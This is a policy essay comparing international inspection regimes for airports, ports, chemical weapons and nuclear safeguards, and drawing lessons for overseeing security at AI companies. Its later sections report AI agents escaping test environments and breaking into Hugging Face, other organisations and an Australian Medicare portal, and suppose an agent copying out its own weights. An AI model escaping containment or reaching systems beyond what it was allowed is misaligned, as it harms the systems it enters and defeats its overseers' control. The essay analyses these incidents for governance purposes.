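ICAO cannot enforce its standards, as Decker and Rauhut point out. But a government can refuse flights from an airport it distrusts.

The U.S. Code's *Security standards at foreign airports* requires American officials to assess foreign airports that have flights to the United States, using at least the standards in Annex 17. An airport that falls short normally has 90 days to improve. If it does not, the United States publishes its name, displays the name at American airports and requires airlines to warn their passengers. The United States may also restrict the airlines that use the airport, and it can act at once if the danger is immediate.

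Venezuela shows that politics affects these decisions. The United States suspended direct commercial flights between the two countries in 2019, partly because of unrest, the risk of government action against Americans, and its inspectors' inability to get into Venezuelan airports, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Rescission of the Suspension of All Direct Commercial Passenger and Cargo Flights* (2026). In January 2026, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro, and the Transportation Department lifted its suspension later that month. Inspectors did not assess the Caracas airport until late February, when they found its security sufficient but made several recommendations.

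TSA's *‘One Stop Security’ Pilot Program Aims to Simplify International Travel* describes a pilot scheme that lets passengers skip a second screening when they change planes in the United States if they come from an airport with security standards comparable to American ones. This also gives an airport a commercial reason to let foreign officials examine its security.

### Ports and ships: binding rules without a clear international inspector

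After the September 2001 attacks, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, produced the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code in just over a year, according to IMO's *Guide to Maritime Security and the ISPS Code* (2012). They adopted it in December 2002. Its first part has been binding since July 2004, and its second part is guidance. Governments must assess their international ports and approve a security plan for each, and ships must carry a certificate showing that their security meets the code.

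Foreign officers can check a ship's certificate but normally may not read its security plan. If they have clear grounds to suspect a breach, section 9.8 of the *ISPS Code* lets them see the relevant parts, but only with the consent of the ship's captain or flag state. The code does not cover warships, much as the nuclear treaty does not cover military material.

When the International Maritime Organization (IMO) created a voluntary audit scheme in 2005, it left security out and asked its committees to consider adding it, according to the International Hydrographic Organization's paper *IMO Audit Scheme*. The audits became compulsory in 2016, and IMO (2026) reports that it has since audited 168 member states. Under the revised rules in IMO (2025), the audits are meant to check maritime safety and environmental protection. They cover the safety of life at sea, and the security code is part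 of the treaty on that subject, so auditors might look at some security matters. But port security still has no compulsory international audit comparable to the one for airports.

Trading partners do most of the outside checking of port security. The US Coast Guard visits foreign ports to assess how well they are protected against terrorism. It can impose conditions on ships that have called at weak ports, such as posting extra guards, before they enter American waters. In August 2025, it listed 22 countries without effective anti-terrorism measures in their ports, including Nigeria and Cambodia (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025). It had just added North Korea, citing the country's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism, which is as much a political judgement as a finding about its ports.

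The U.S. Coast Guard's International Port Security Program also invites trading partners to see how it supervises American ports, which makes it easier for them to accept its visits to their own. But a small country cannot close its ports to American trade if it dislikes what it sees, so the visits put less pressure on the United States than on its smaller partners.

Port security is the field most like nuclear security, because it has a binding treaty but little international review. This partly supports the secrecy explanation. But within 15 months of the September 11 attacks, IMO's members accepted a binding code on protecting every international port, whereas the nuclear treaty's parties had ruled out making INFCIRC/225 binding.

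### Chemical weapons and managed access

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and required its members to declare and destroy their stocks. The members, now 193 states, also declare plants that make or use certain chemicals with peaceful uses. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supervised the destruction of declared stocks, which ended in 2023, and still visit chemical plants. Unlike the nuclear security treaty, the convention fully covers the armed forces.

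Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The organisation's Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Such inspections could take foreigners into military bases and company laboratories that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Negotiators dealt with this through managed access, rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can also limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose, and limit chemical analysis to showing whether banned substances are present. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to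 answer the suspicion in another way.

Suppose inspectors suspect there is nerve gas in a hangar where the host is developing a secret aircraft. Workers can cover the aircraft with a sheet while inspectors sample the floor and drains. The host can then prove its innocence without revealing the aircraft's shape, which does not matter to the inspectors.

Britain tried such methods in practice inspections at its own military sites before governments agreed on the treaty. Other pressures also helped produce agreement. Iraq had killed thousands of people with chemical weapons in the 1980s, and the end of the Cold War made the American and Soviet governments readier to give up their stocks. The treaty also restricts trade with states that stay out, and American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they would otherwise have lost exports.

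No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, the British government blamed Russia, but it asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify the poison and did not demand access to Russian laboratories. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that he judges a threat to national security. The treaty shows that governments will agree to intrusive inspection in principle, but whether they would allow it at their most sensitive sites is untested.

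### Safeguards: inspectors inside nuclear plants

IAEA safeguards are the most relevant comparison because the inspectors visit many of the same sites that nuclear security is meant to protect. The model agreement of 1972 limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants, partly because industry in countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. It also required the agency to protect confidential information. A government can keep sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors study them there. It can also object to individual inspectors, a power Iran used in 2023 to exclude several of the most experienced inspectors.

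Centrifuge plants were difficult to inspect because anyone who learned the design of the machines could use it to make weapons-grade uranium. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned or were developing such plants agreed with the IAEA to allow a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls each year. Brazil put screens around its centrifuges at Resende in 2004, and the agency eventually accepted an arrangement that hid much of the machinery but still let inspectors check the uranium.

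The 1972 limits failed badly in Iraq. Before 1991, Iraq carried out some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to ones the IAEA was inspecting, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010). That discovery led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to every building on a nuclear site. A committee of member states worked on the agency's draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the IAEA's Board approved the text in May 1997.

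Article 7 of the protocol allows managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to protect commercial secrets, and "to meet safety or physical protection requirements". Negotiators thus anticipated that inspectors might see guards, locks and alarms, and they let the host shield these from view instead of keeping the inspectors out. The arrangements must still let the agency give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity at the place. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

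Rosenthal and colleagues credit the agreement partly to strong American leadership, shared alarm over Iraq and concern about North Korea. The nuclear-armed parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had to accept some of the measures. The United States accepted all of them with a national security exception, while China and Russia accepted only those related to activities in states without nuclear weapons. Governments worried about cost also won concessions. For example, states must report exports of specialised nuclear equipment, but the agency does not systematically verify them.

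Confidentiality rules do not remove the risk of spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections of Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Those inspections were separate from ordinary IAEA safeguards, but any government asked to admit foreign security inspectors can cite them as a reason to refuse.

### Did nuclear security lack what the other fields had?

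The fields that accepted binding rules shared three conditions to varying degrees: access to a market, likely victims outside the inspected state, and inspection of powerful states as well as weak ones.

Nuclear security most clearly lacks the leverage of market access. A bomb loaded at one airport can explode over another country the same day, so governments can insist on good security before they let a plane land. Decker and Rauhut likewise attribute the aviation and shipping rules to constant traffic between countries and to actual and potential harm. Reactors don't travel, and a badly guarded plutonium store need not send anything abroad.

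Nuclear trade provides some pressure. The United States sends officials to foreign sites that hold American-supplied nuclear material to check their protection against INFCIRC/225, and some sites have fallen short. But suppliers have little influence over countries that make their own fuel, including several of those with the most weapons-usable material. Stopping fuel deliveries could also leave a customer short of electricity. A supplier is therefore unlikely to do it over a security lapse such as a broken fence, whereas an airline can change its route to avoid a poorly secured airport.

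Failures of nuclear security were also likely to harm people outside the inspected state, but airline passengers had already died because of poor security at foreign airports. In 1988, a suitcase bomb that had passed through several airports destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, and most of the dead were Americans. No nuclear theft has had a comparable result, so the comparison suggests that governments accept binding inspection more because of harm they have experienced than harm they can foresee.

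Nuclear security partly lacked the reciprocity found in other inspection regimes. ICAO audits the United States and China as well as small states, and the nuclear-armed states had to accept some of the Additional Protocol before others would agree to it. Those states could also have accepted regular security reviews of their civil nuclear sites, but opening their military material to review would have been a much bigger concession than letting auditors into airports. Other governments accepted aviation and shipping rules that also exclude the military, but the exclusion matters less there because most of the passengers and cargo at risk are civilian.

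European Union members already accept binding security inspections of their airports and ports by European Commission officials. No EU law gives those officials the same task for the protection of nuclear sites, even though the governments, police forces and courts are the same. General concern for sovereignty therefore cannot explain the difference. Airports and ports share a single market in which people and goods move freely, while each nuclear site can remain a national concern. France and, until it left the EU, the United Kingdom were also members with nuclear weapons and strong reasons to keep outsiders away from related sites.

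### Checking procedures is not the same as defeating an attack

Defenders of the current nuclear arrangement can reply that inspectors in these fields have an easier job. Safeguards inspectors count material and look for undeclared activity, chemical inspectors look for banned substances, and ICAO's auditors check whether a country has rules and applies them. None of them certifies that a site could defeat six attackers with rifles and explosives, which is what other governments most need to know about a plutonium store.

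Aviation gives this reply considerable support. In 2015, leaked results of undercover tests showed that American airport screeners had missed mock weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts. The United States had well-developed rules and a large, trained staff, so an audit of its procedures would have revealed much less than the tests did.

Managed access also works less well for nuclear security. In the hangar example, the host's secret is unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. At a plutonium store, the host wants to keep guard numbers and response times secret, but inspectors cannot judge the defences without them. Aviation is therefore the better model for this information, because a small team sees sensitive details, the host keeps the report and other governments get a rough score.

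Even that model would need a common standard. Annex 17 sets the same minimum rules for every international airport, while each country writes its own secret design basis threat for its nuclear sites. A foreign reviewer could find that a site met its national standard and still not know whether that standard was high enough. If governments agreed on a minimum threat, as Podvig suggested, reviewers could check whether the national standard met it without publishing either the standard or the test results.

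Much of nuclear security consists of procedures that an inspector can check, such as vetting staff and keeping exact accounts of material. An inspector who could not judge how well the guards at Y-12 would fight could still have asked why nobody had repaired the broken camera.

Nuclear safety reviews have a similar limit. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) do not certify that a reactor would survive an earthquake or tsunami, yet governments accepted the review. Security inspectors cannot guarantee that guards would win a fight, but that is a reason to expect less from a security review, not to go without one.

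## What this implies for international oversight of AI lab security

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, can fail at security in two quite different ways. Someone can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The company's own AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, can also break into systems without permission.

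Stealing a model's weights is like stealing nuclear material, because the harm comes later and elsewhere, and investigators may never trace it to its source. A break-in by an AI agent is more like a reactor accident, because the victim notices it and can often tell where it came from. Going by the nuclear record, governments will probably make rules about agents sooner than about stolen weights.

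### Theft of model weights

A site that keeps exact accounts of its plutonium can discover a theft because some of the material will be missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an AI company has to detect the act of copying by monitoring who opens the files and how much data leaves its network.

A limit on outgoing data slows a thief down much as a fence does. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a thief could send them out in a little over two hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights at 10 million bits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025, but they don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

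The best-known leaks of AI models came to light because someone published the stolen or leaked copy. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral acknowledged that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. A government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them. Companies may also keep quiet about break-ins. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. The company had told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

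Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. A thief would still need specialised chips to run a large model for many users, so theft by a state or a large criminal group is a greater worry than theft by an individual.

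Model weights are easier to protect than plutonium, at least politically, for two reasons. First, an AI company has a stronger interest of its own in security than the operator of a plutonium plant, because a rival with its weights could sell the same product, though that interest does not extend to everyone a thief might harm. Second, weights lose their value as other models catch up. Some companies publish theirs for anyone to download, and a theft hardly matters once a published model is as capable as the stolen one. An AI company may therefore need to protect a model's weights for only months, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years.

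### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Tracing the attack to its probable source took about a week and did not depend on a treaty.

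Other cases took longer to disclose. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions, among other incidents, that OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

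The attack on Hugging Face did not clearly harm another country, because the company is American, though it has users all over the world. The Medicare case did cross a border, because an American company's agents got into an Australian government service. Neither incident did nearly as much damage as Chernobyl.

Officials still reacted quickly. In September, a European Commission spokesman said it was high time for the companies to get their most advanced models under control, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment that relayed a report from the technology news service Heise. The Commission sent the companies formal questions. The United States and China agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and President Trump signed a safety accord with six technology companies.

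An agent's escape from its test environment and the loss of model weights can be a single event, because the escaped agent might copy its own weights to an outside computer. Limits on outgoing network traffic help against both, just as spare generators help a reactor survive both storms and sabotage.

### What binds whom

No worldwide treaty covers security at AI companies. This table sets out what existed in early December 2026.

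| Arrangement | Binding or voluntary | Reach | What it covers | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Binding | EU, including foreign companies that sell there | Protection of the model and its computers; reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | EU | A security goal, safeguards and a report on each model | The AI Office; summaries for the public |
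| Commission's requests, August 2026 | Binding, though titled "simple" | EU | Answers on security, outside evaluation and monitoring | The AI Office |
| California's law of 2025 | Binding | One American state | A published safety framework; reports of some incidents | The public; the state |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | National | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The company's board |
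| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Voluntary | Two companies | Outside evaluators working inside the company | The evaluators and the company |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Political agreement | Two countries | Warning of serious incidents | The two governments |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to binding international rules on AI lab security. Companies whose models could cause large-scale harm must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber attack. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations could cause such harm. An open licence does not automatically exempt a developer from these duties, according to a summary by the Arabic news site Arab48.

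The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, lets companies show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it gain "increased legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a reprint of the Commission's announcement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

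The Code's chapter on safety and security requires a company to set a security goal that specifies which attackers, including outsiders and insiders, its safeguards are meant to stop. This goal resembles a nuclear site's design basis threat, except that the company writes it instead of the state. The chapter exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which reflects how quickly weights lose their value.

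The Code also gives the regulator more information than the public. Companies send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks. Companies may remove anything from them that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The parties to the Physical Protection Convention could have agreed to a similar arrangement in 2005, but they have no body that receives full reports.

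The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It used the first of these powers within the month, sending one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, including how they guard against physical and human threats, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

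It is not entirely clear whether a company could have refused to answer. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, companies may ignore a simple request, but they can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, requests to model developers rest on a different article of the law, which lets the Commission require the documents.

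The requests about security went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Euronews. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that many of its duties apply when a company puts a model on the European market, but the agents got out during the companies' own tests. The AI Office is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

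#### The United States

California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so developers need not report a theft that causes neither. The law does not require yearly outside audits, which were part of a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

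No federal law requires companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

The signatories of the one-page White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The first layer includes preventing models from hacking other systems, but none of the four covers theft of model weights. The signatories acknowledged that the measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

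In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

Anthropic went a little further in September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator stations at every nuclear power plant, but those inspectors work for the government, and plant operators cannot dismiss them.

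#### The United States and China

On 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither defines an incident in its passage on the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that either side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

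The channel is more like the 1986 convention on early notification than the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS). It is for warnings after something has gone wrong, and it gives neither government a right to ask how the other's companies prevent such incidents.

It also has a weakness that the 1986 convention lacked, because a government may not know what has happened inside a private AI company. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor and knew what had happened there. Delo argues that the leading AI companies in both countries do not give their governments the information the channel would need. Chinese officials have wide powers over companies, but these are spread among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes with no authority to demand access to models. An international duty to warn would therefore work only if each country first required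 its own companies to report to it.

### Sovereignty over private companies

Sovereignty should be a smaller obstacle in AI than in nuclear security. Private companies own the models and mostly guard them with their own staff, so a government that let foreign reviewers into OpenAI would not be exposing its police or army. The Commission is already questioning American companies without a treaty, and Arab48 reports that it sent requests to Chinese companies too. The Commission can do this because the companies want access to its market, and American officials can assess foreign airports for the same reason.

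Market access gives regulators limited leverage, because even if a company keeps a model out of Europe, its agents can still break into European computers.

In practice, governments invoke sovereignty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls "SI", for "super intelligence". He also complained that rules could destroy the technology's potential, which is an economic objection. It is hard to tell which objection matters more to him.

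Sovereignty will probably matter more if governments come to treat the leading companies as part of national defence. A company cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service without help from its own government's intelligence agencies, so a reviewer judging the whole defence would have to ask about that help, as a reviewer of a plutonium store would. A broad military exclusion in an AI treaty could also take a company's most important model out of review altogether, because soldiers and office workers may use the same weights. Governments can avoid this overlap with warheads by storing them in separate buildings. The EU's AI Act already exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, much as the Physical Protection Convention leaves out military material.

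### Two kinds of secret

A reviewer at an AI company could learn its trade secrets, including the weights, the training methods and plans for new products. The reviewer could also learn details of its defences, including the layout of its networks, who has access to the weights and how staff detect a break-in.

Managed access of the kind chemical weapons inspectors accept can protect a lab's trade secrets. A reviewer does not need to open a file to find out how many people have access to it. The lab's defences are harder to keep secret because they are what the reviewer has come to examine.

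Secrecy also protects an AI company's defences less well than it protects a nuclear site's. As Swire argued about software in general, attackers can keep trying until they learn what the company is hiding. But an attacker can be anywhere in the world, and a leaked network plan could be useful to thousands of people. On balance, it is better to show the defences to a few reviewers and keep them from the public.

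The biggest difference from nuclear security is the likely thief. Governments that guard plutonium mainly fear terrorists, whom nearly all of them regard as a common enemy. AI companies have most reason to fear another government's intelligence service, and that government might sit on the review. American companies would be unlikely to explain their network defences to Chinese reviewers, or Chinese companies to American ones. Both countries have reason to discuss how to contain AI agents, though, because neither gains if its own companies lose control of them. The argument for secrecy is therefore weaker for containment, although a containment method may still reveal something about how a company builds its agents.

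Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety cooperation supports a cautious version of this. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding studied American help to Russia and China and concluded that sharing complex safety technologies takes close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

### Harm that people noticed

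The third explanation, that governments act on harm they have seen and traced, fits AI best so far. The break-ins by AI agents were visible and led to official questions within weeks. The accord's signatories promised to stop models from hacking, and one of their December deadlines was for a process to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Stolen weights received much less attention, though a theft could do more harm in the long run.

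There are other explanations for the timing. A law passed in 2024 had already set the date when the EU's enforcement powers would begin, so the Commission might have sent requests that August in any case. It sent the copyright questions the same month, and they were unrelated to the break-ins. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes only that the requests came a few weeks after the incidents. The US-China channel was one result of a summit that also dealt with trade and military matters.

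The speed of the response to the break-ins may also be misleading. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on accident warnings within months but took eight years to agree on safety reviews. Their work on AI since July 2026 mostly resembles the early agreements. The EU's questions about prevention are an exception, but they are based on a law the EU wrote two years before the break-ins.

A publicly known theft of model weights that had done no visible harm would be a clear test of this explanation. If governments responded with compulsory review, the explanation would be much weaker.

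### Competition and speed

Nuclear power companies agreed to review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators partly because most of them did not compete. A utility in Japan and one in France, for example, sell electricity to different people. AI companies sell to the same customers and hire from the same small group of researchers, so an Anthropic engineer who reviewed OpenAI's network would be looking at a rival's work. A similar association would therefore be awkward to set up for AI companies. They would more easily accept reviewers with no stake in the industry, but fewer of those reviewers would know how a leading laboratory works.

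Competition also discourages companies from tightening security, because researchers who must ask permission to use a model work more slowly, and a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that companies under competitive pressure might sell products they had not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Common rules reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, which gives companies a reason to want them. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the risk, because companies that feel safer release less mature systems sooner.

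The same pressure exists between countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that China objected. At the meeting, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks.

AI's faster pace of change may be the hardest difference to deal with. The 2005 Amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. On the same timetable, an AI treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2038, and any technical rule in it would probably be useless by then. Reviews every three years, as under the CNS, would also be too slow, since a company may replace its main model several times between reviews.

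### Proposals for an international body

Most proposals for international oversight of AI borrow from the IAEA. OpenAI's leaders suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023, and Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, "Chips for Peace", is modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Leading countries would regulate their own companies, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of chips to countries that do not join. Another of the works revives the 1946 American plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority.

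Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt the training of very large models. One co-author works for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a halt. The paper's scheme would track advanced chips from factory to user, cap how much computing a cluster of chips can do, and use inspections and audits to catch cheating. The paper cites IAEA safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models, but acknowledges that the political will may not exist.

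Gomes doubts that keeping weights secret can work at all. He argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. He would rather build checks into the chips, so that an international body with some of the IAEA's functions could verify how people use them. These checks would help with published weights as well as stolen ones, but introducing them would take years because the chips already in use lack them.

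Schemes for international AI oversight mostly copy the IAEA's safeguards, which do not cover how well a site is guarded. A body that counted chips could confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model without checking whether the permitted ones were protected from theft.

Aviation is a closer precedent. In 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for how well they regulate AI. Member countries would refuse to trade AI products with countries that failed certification. This would give governments some of the leverage they have in aviation, where they can refuse flights. That leverage would be hard to use against the United States or China, because most other countries depend on their models and chips.

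### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Hatz collects the main objections to learning from nuclear history. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful almost everywhere in the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, people disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

These objections are strong reasons not to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which depends on scarce material that inspectors can measure. They are weaker reasons not to apply lessons from nuclear security reviews to AI labs, because power reactors are also civilian, many belong to companies, and governments also disagreed about the risk of nuclear theft. Copied files are hard to detect and inspectors cannot count them afterwards, which is a reason to examine how a company protects its files.

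Fairness is a more serious objection. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Governments without leading AI companies could see a security treaty the same way, especially if it also made model weights harder to obtain. The usual answer is that the strongest countries have to accept the same review as the others, as they did in aviation. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to do so.

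Some writers in the nuclear literature warn against secrecy itself. Hatz cites Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos, so even exceptional security may not preserve a lead for long. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. Both points are reasons for modest expectations of a review. It could make stealing model weights slower and more expensive, but it could not ensure that a determined state would fail.

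Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. Her sample leans towards that view, since she included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear field. Her reply is still sound for nuclear security, where the record consists largely of rules that governments weakened or left out.

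### Design choices from the nuclear record

#### Report that rules exist

A treaty could require each government to report whether it has security rules for its leading AI companies, which body enforces them, when that body last tested compliance, and how many serious incidents companies reported. This information would not help a thief, and it would give other governments specific points to ask about.

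One argument against a reporting duty for AI lab security is that many governments neglect the similar duty they already have for nuclear security. Written rules also prove little about practice, since an AI company's staff could ignore an excellent policy. Governments report much more reliably under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which holds meetings where they answer questions about their reports, so the duty is probably worth having only with a similar meeting. Even then, it would be a better check on regulators than on companies.

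#### Fix the review dates in the treaty

Drafters of an AI treaty should follow the CNS and set a maximum interval between reviews, perhaps a year, and add a special meeting after any serious incident. Governments could then avoid a review only by breaking the treaty, whereas under the nuclear security treaty they can avoid one by not requesting it. Even the attacks of September 2001 did not bring back the peer review that negotiators had ruled out, so drafters should not count on adding review dates later.

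One objection is that a yearly meeting may become a formality. Small countries already fail to send reports that are due every three years, and most have no leading AI company to report on. Full reports could be compulsory only for countries whose companies train models above a set size, currently very few, while the others could attend and ask questions. Another objection is that a treaty with fixed dates might never win American support. Governments could start with a political commitment like the nuclear security pledge of 2014, but it would need the fixed dates and meetings that the pledge lacked.

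The treaty should leave technical standards out. Governments refused to make such standards binding for either nuclear safety or nuclear security, and AI standards would go out of date before the treaty took effect. It would be safer to put them in an annex that the parties can change by vote.

#### Audit under confidentiality

Aviation auditors and the World Association of Nuclear Operators both conduct compulsory reviews and keep the reports private. The accord's outside auditors could do the same for AI companies if they followed a common method and a public body had the right to see their findings.

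Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, so a company that disliked strict findings could look for a more lenient firm the next year. The reports are also confidential, which makes it easy to hide bad findings, as the IAEA's mostly favourable press releases on its security missions suggest.

An audit firm that had visited every leading company would hold a description of all their defences, making it the industry's most attractive target for spies. Reviewers could work on the company's premises and leave their notes there, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive plant designs. They could also test the defences, for example by placing a dummy file the size of a model's weights on the company's network and having a team try to get it out undetected. That would reveal more than a review of documents, much as undercover tests at American airports did. A single successful defence would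 still prove little, because the next thief might try another method.

#### Publish graded summaries

Governments see charts of each other's aviation security. Similar grades for AI companies need a common scale, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, provides one. It describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nuclear security has never had a public scale like this.

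Grading AI labs on security can do harm. A low grade would show thieves which lab to try first, and a high one might encourage a company to relax. Companies would aim for whatever the grade measured, and a regulator might hesitate to mark down a national champion. Grades also go out of date quickly if attackers gain better tools, including AI ones.

As a partial remedy, the aviation rules suggest giving a company a short time to fix a serious fault and telling other governments only that a fault remains. The next table applies this approach to AI companies.

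| Information | Who could see it | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| That a country has security rules for AI companies, and who enforces them | Everyone | Almost none |
| Number of serious incidents and how many the companies have fixed | Everyone, after a delay | Companies may report fewer incidents |
| A company's security level on a common scale | Other governments; the public after repairs | A low grade points thieves to the weakest company |
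| That a serious fault is still open, without details | Other governments | One of them may be a thief |
| Network layout, staff with access, detailed test results | The company, its regulator and the reviewers | A leak would help someone plan a theft |

The fourth row is the hardest to carry over from aviation. Governments can share warnings about a weak airport because very few of them want to attack airliners. Several governments would like to have another country's model weights, though, and even a warning without details would tell them which company to attack while it was still vulnerable. A government might therefore share warnings about weight security only with allies, and its rivals would see only the published totals. It could share warnings about weak containment of AI agents much more widely, because there the other governments are possible victims rather than possible thieves.
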